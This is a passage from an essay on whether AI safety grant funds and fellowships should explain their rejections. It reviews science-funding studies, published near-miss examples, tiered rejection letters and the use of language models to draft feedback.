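People other than the applicant also base decisions on a rejection. Hepburn described a pattern in which a fund rejects one project because it hopes for a better version of the same idea. Another group that might have provided that version hears about the rejection, concludes that funders don't want such projects, and never applies. A grant that a similar project won a year earlier can also mislead rejected applicants who don't know that the funding bar has since moved.

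Reasons can also help applicants decide whether to fund a project themselves. In the comments on the EAIF dispute, an anonymous applicant recalled that after a rejection several years earlier, a member of the team considered paying for the project himself. He wanted to spend the money elsewhere if the project was not good enough, so the applicant asked the fund to help them decide. By the applicant's account, the manager raised concerns on the feedback call that the proposal had already addressed, and in the end could not defend the rejection. The applicant got neither funding nor useful feedback, but warned that some of these memories might be wrong.

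### Evidence from science funding

Nobody seems to have measured what happens to rejected applicants in AI safety. An audit of 17 talent programmes, excerpted on the same page as *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants*, found that none had published any follow-up of the applicants it rejected. Larger scientific funders have kept better records.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who had narrowly missed or narrowly won a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A near miss predicted a more than 10 percent chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system. The near-miss scientists who stayed went on to outperform the narrow winners, and the researchers argued that the departure of weaker scientists did not fully explain this. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and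 van de Rijt, 2018) made a similar comparison among recent PhDs in a Dutch programme. Over the next eight years, narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often.

Both studies suggest that funders lose capable people who narrowly miss the funding cutoff. Neither tests whether explanations would keep them. The NIH sends rejected applicants its reviewers' comments, so a good many people left despite receiving reasons.

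Scientists' opinions of such comments are mixed. In *Grant Review Feedback* (2021), Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues surveyed grant applicants, and 56 to 60 percent found the feedback fair, well written and well informed. Fewer than 40 percent found it very useful for improving their research or later proposals. Successful applicants rated it more favourably, and some respondents blamed its limited usefulness on intense competition and disagreement between review panels. These results support Zhang's doubt that comments often improve a plan, but they offer little evidence about the value of simply learning how close an application came to being funded.

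Some applicants credit feedback on failed proposals with helping them win later grants. EDLI's *Celebrating our Unfunded Grants* (2025), from a teaching unit at Michigan State University, describes three failed proposals for flexible courses and credits the work and feedback on them with helping to win a US National Science Foundation grant in 2023. The unit chose this as a favourite example, and its staff also gained experience with each attempt, so it is hard to know how much the feedback contributed.

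### Replies to the complaints

Neither side has estimated how much applicants would gain from reasons, so one commenter suggested asking applicants how much lower a chance of funding they would accept for brief or detailed feedback. An inexpensive survey could ask this, and the answers would show whether people want feedback enough to give something up for it.

Another reply is that applicants shouldn't take a fund's opinion so seriously. Asked in 2023 what rejected newcomers should think, Zhang said that funding decisions are very noisy, that the LTFF had probably made many mistakes, and that young effective altruists "vastly overestimate" the worth of Zhang's judgement. Zhang suggested that anyone still excited about their project consider pursuing it in their own time or with other money. This is good advice for applicants who were nearly funded, but it could lead someone whose plan the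 manager thought hopeless to waste another year. Applicants who aren't given reasons can't tell which group they are in.

Applicants can also ask other people for feedback. A commenter who had received both grants and rejections recommended careers advisers, local group leaders and staff at effective altruist organisations, and suggested applying if they all liked the idea. Others objected that most applicants know nobody who understands how grantmakers think. The founder of EA Romania, himself a group leader, didn't know what the EAIF wanted. Friends who do understand the funders are also busy, find harsh feedback at least as awkward to give as fund managers do, and know less than those managers about a fund's current priorities.

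One commenter agreed that repeated rejection without feedback drives people out of the movement, but still opposed asking grantmakers for more of it. The people who control the money trust very few others to evaluate proposals, and writing feedback would leave those few with even less time. The commenter wanted donors to spread their money among more decision-makers and the community to stop telling people "when in doubt, apply". With fewer applications, evaluators might have time to explain their decisions. But the people who most need to stop applying would first have to learn that they are far below the bar, which they can't learn from a rejection without reasons.

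## Cheaper ways to tell applicants where they stood

A funder can tell applicants they are far below the bar without writing to each one personally. The LTFF began doing a little of this in 2023 by publishing fictionalised examples of applications that narrowly missed funding. Other methods take a minute or two per applicant, and language models have made even long letters quick to write.

### Information for everyone

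In November 2023 Parikh published ten examples of applications that the LTFF had very narrowly turned down for lack of money. Each was based on one to three real applications from roughly the previous three months, with details changed to protect the applicants. One applicant had spent seven years as a software engineer at prominent technology companies and wanted $50,000 for six months to move into technical AI safety. Another, with less than three years of professional experience, wanted $40,000 to spend six months on AI policy in Washington. The smallest request was $7,000, from a recent Cambridge master's graduate who was preparing a paper on how AI models could learn social norms.

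Such a list takes the same work whether a fund rejects 50 people or 700. No evaluator comments on an identifiable person, so hardly any of the grantmakers' objections apply. Applicants learn roughly how good a proposal has to be, but they still have to compare their own with the examples, and one commenter thought most people were bad at judging this. Parikh also described each applicant's strengths but said very little about their weaknesses.

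Parikh worried that the list might discourage promising people. A reader suggested showing grants just above the bar instead, but was told that those looked much the same because quality did not drop sharply at the bar. That would reassure applicants who knew they had narrowly missed.

A later list from the Long-Term Future Fund mixed narrow rejections with narrow acceptances. Its entries ranged from $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a language model with readable programs to $175,000 for three years of a PhD on the predictability of AI systems. A reader complained that they couldn't tell which projects had been accepted. The fund wrote these lists mainly for donors, who hardly need to know, since their money would pay for projects of about this quality either way. But that information is probably the most useful thing the list could have given applicants.

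Overall acceptance rates are less informative than examples, but a funder can improve on them by publishing the numbers at each stage. Effective Altruism Grants, an earlier programme with a budget of £500,000, received 722 applications. According to the *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, staff rejected 413 at the first screening, scored the other 309 on track record, values and plans, and interviewed 63. Someone turned down after an interview could work out that they had been in roughly the top 9 percent. An applicant who had no interview would also need to know whether staff had scored the application.

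In a forum post about low-cost feedback, a civil servant suggested that funders tell applicants in one sentence that their application was complete and within scope, and was rejected after careful review. This is close to what Huszár wanted from the Future Fund. A commenter suggested telling every rejected applicant that the competition was much stronger than expected, preferably with concrete evidence. At the end of 2022, the LTFF could have told them that it had just raised its bar, and by how much.

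David Kristoffersson, writing as an applicant, proposed that funders publish statistics on their evaluations. Evaluators would score each application, with numbers or a yes or no, on the things that helped or hurt it. If a funder reported that half of its rejected proposals did not explain convincingly how the work would reduce risk, future applicants would know to check theirs, although those already rejected would not know which half they were in. The LTFF could not easily have compiled such statistics from its records, because managers gave each application one overall score and a short summary.

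Kristoffersson expected the objection that applicants would game the criteria. He replied that if the criteria are good proxies for value, people who aim at them will produce better applications and better projects. But according to Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy*, very few reliable proxies for the quality of a grant exist, and even fewer are hard to game. A funder could safely publish how many proposals had no clear budget or named no team, but publishing figures on what impresses its evaluators would be riskier.

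### A note on how close the application came

One rejected applicant recalled SFF telling them that their proposal would get no detailed feedback because it was not in the top N percent of rejections (they did not give the figure). They gave up on that version of the project and still thought this was the right decision. SFF's evaluators already rank proposals, so the applicant thought the message took no extra work.

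A message like this also gives no advice, so it avoids Zhang's main worry about brief comments, which was that applicants would follow them too closely. The LTFF could not have copied it exactly, because it did not rank applications and its scores meant little far from the threshold. It could not honestly have told applicants which tenth of the rejections they were in. But managers did try to judge whether an application would reach the threshold, and they could have told applicants who came close that they had. This would have taken a few working days a year at most.

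Some fellowships already send such notes. SPAR, which pairs newcomers with research mentors, has a separate letter for rejected applicants in the top 10 percent. Lateral Workshop, an introductory programme, also writes differently to its strongest rejected applicants. In the earlier worked example, a "top tenth" note more than doubled the applicant's estimated chance of a grant next time.

An applicant's ranking is more informative when evaluators have read the application carefully. In its 2026 rounds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) requires evaluators only to skim each eligible application, so a low ranking may reflect a few minutes' reading. The evaluators also change from round to round, and SFF warns repeat applicants that new evaluators may have different opinions.

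Many SFF applicants may never be ranked. A project is guaranteed consideration only if it first receives a Speculation Grant, which one of a group of trusted individuals can approve before the main round. SFF notifies the projects that get one. Applicants who have heard nothing two weeks after the deadline can infer that nobody backed them in time, but they can't tell whether anyone read the proposal and decided against it.

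### A reason from a list

*Astral Codex Ten*, a blog that runs its own grants programme, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025 and gave the other 612 applicants one public list of reasons. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the evaluators rejected many good ideas because they could not study them deeply enough, had conflicts of interest or lacked the money. Other good ideas did not suit the programme's approach, and the blog described a few applicants as "suffering from LLM psychosis", a term for delusions that long conversations with a chatbot can feed. The list can't have taken long to write, but each applicant had to guess which reason applied to them. The evaluators could have marked the relevant reason for each applicant, though they might not have wanted to tell someone that the reason was LLM psychosis.

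The civil servant's post includes a version for job applicants. The employer lists what it looked for, such as relevant experience and Python programming skills, and tells each candidate which of these it found. The Civil Service publishes its categories and scoring guide before interviews and sends candidates their scores afterwards. Kristoffersson suggested automating this for grants. An applicant would write from the email address they had applied with, and the system would reply with whatever scores the funder was willing to share.

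A manager who has just written a summary can tick a box in seconds. One box can cover decisions that rested on several small doubts, so the list need not misrepresent them. Shlegeris's worry about angry applicants is harder to address, because some will be angry about the reason itself, however well the fund words it. A list still helps, because the fund has to word each reason only once, and several people can review ten standard sentences far more easily than 700 letters.

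That is most likely when the reason is doubt about the applicant. The civil servant's solution was to write about missing evidence, such as by saying the application did not make clear who would carry out the idea. This is kinder than saying the team looks weak. It is accurate if the evaluator has seen only a form, but misleading if they have read the applicant's earlier work and thought it poor. It also encourages the applicant to send the missing evidence. The civil servant had heard that one organisation, Ought, gave feedback partly to receive such corrections, but a fund as short of staff as the LTFF would probably have had to rule out appeals.

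### Different letters for different groups

ML4Good, which runs introductory AI safety courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter. It puts applicants who nearly got in on a waiting list, encourages overqualified applicants to apply as teachers, and points people who chose the wrong track towards a better one. Other versions are for applicants who are too young, at the wrong career stage, or unlikely to get in. Each version gives a reason and advice, and the evaluator only has to choose one. Most of the work is in writing the letters at the start.

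A rejected applicant compiled the review of rejection letters cited earlier and last updated it in September 2026. They gathered letters that they and their colleagues had received, asked programmes for others, and used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to look for common features. A few organisations had sent only a few generic sentences. Among the better examples, Constellation explained what it looked for and what had made past applicants stand out, and MARS, a mentored research programme, followed up about a month later with more information and encouragement. Horizon's career accelerator invited its top rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington and offered them $400 in credit towards application reviews.

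The review is a good source of ideas but weak evidence about what works. The sample depended on who the reviewer knew and which programmes answered. The reviewer singled out the letters with the most guidance and resources, but did not measure whether the people who received them applied again, improved or stayed in the field. The letters also came from fellowships and courses, which can sort people by experience and track and often know of another suitable course. Grant proposals are more varied, and SFF states that it gives no individual guidance on alternative funders.

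A grant fund could manage with a few versions of its rejection letter. It might tell some applicants that their project was out of scope, others that it was good enough to fund in a better year, and others that a revised proposal would probably fail. The last version would be the most awkward to send, and evaluators would be tempted to choose a gentler one. The Lisbon fellowship's polite letter to applicants who were not near misses was too gentle in this way.

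### Letters drafted by a language model

One of the reviewer's colleagues reached the third stage of the application to MATS, a selective research mentoring programme, and received very long feedback on their work test, with resources chosen for their project. A language model had generated much of it. If grantmakers could do the same, the objection that feedback takes too much time would be much weaker. Evaluators' notes may be unfit to share, but a model can do most of the rewriting in seconds. Someone would still have to read each letter, but that would take a minute or two, while writing one might take fifteen.

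Making such letters accurate is harder. MATS had a completed test to comment on, but a model expanding the LTFF's brief notes on a clear rejection into a full page would have had to add its own criticisms. Those might be good, but they would not be the reasons for the decision, and an applicant who addressed them all might be no closer to a grant. Applicants can also ask a model to criticise a proposal before they submit it, so the funder can add only what its own evaluator thought, which may fit in two sentences.

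A long letter could also make over-updating worse, because fluent, specific comments look like the result of careful study. It makes gaming easier too, since an applicant can give the comments to another model and within an hour have a proposal that appears to address every point. Lightcone Commons already gives its evaluators each application's score from Pangram, a tool that detects machine-written text.

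An AI model can soften the tone of a rejection letter, but applicants may resent getting one from a machine. Someone answering for EA Funds doubted that automated feedback would make a fund seem warmer, because warmth comes from showing that a person will spend time on the applicant's concerns. The same person hoped to add some simple, low-cost feedback to a dashboard that EA Funds had built with Manifund, a project-funding website. They predicted that something reasonable would be ready within the year. EA Funds did not mention such a feature when it launched the Transformative AI Fund in 2026.

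Applicants may also suspect that the model made the decision. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* reported academics' dismay that an AI tool had rejected half the proposals before any person read them, in a cybersecurity call funded by UK Research and Innovation, a public body. A fund that uses a model only to draft letters would do well to tell applicants who read their proposals and who decided.

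### Letting applicants see the evaluation

A funder could show applicants what evaluators have already written rather than write them a separate letter. Manifund comes closest, because its proposals are public and people can comment on them. Habryka, for example, set out his own organisation's record there in *Lightcone Infrastructure*. When a potential donor comments on why they are not giving, the applicant learns the reason and can reply. But donors don't have to comment, and an unfunded project may get no comments. Public criticism also raises the problems that Zhang saw in publishing explanations.

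On Lightcone Commons, evaluators write for funders. They receive 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them, and funders are more likely to follow recommendations that come with an explanation. Evaluators gain nothing comparable from explaining a rejection to the applicant. By default, all funders and evaluators can see an evaluator's ranking, but no setting lets applicants read a written assessment. In later rounds, evaluators will be able to read past comments about an organisation if the commenters made them broadly visible. A rejected applicant who reapplies may therefore face evaluators who have read criticism that the applicant has never seen.

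According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, evaluators may choose to publish their rankings, including each project's name and how much of the recommended funding it received. The platform encourages them to rank many more projects than their expected budget would cover, so a published ranking could show some unfunded applicants how close they came, but not why they weren't funded.

Lightcone Commons had decided its first round by mid-November 2026 and published a report on what it funded. What it told rejected applicants doesn't seem to be public. The platform could add a setting that shares an assessment with the applicant. Some evaluators would then write less frankly, or spend some of the time the setting was meant to save writing a second version for the applicant. But if Zhang was right that the LTFF could nearly always have shared its thoughts, many assessments would need little editing.

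The Transformative AI Fund's first quarterly report had apparently not come out by early December 2026, though it is not due until the end of the year. EA Funds has promised performance figures, breakdowns by cause area and grant size, and an account of the remaining challenges, and has asked people to judge the fund by these reports rather than its launch announcement. The promised write-ups cover only funded projects. Without writing to individual applicants, the staff could add the number of applications rejected at each stage and a few fictionalised near misses, clearly marked as rejections.
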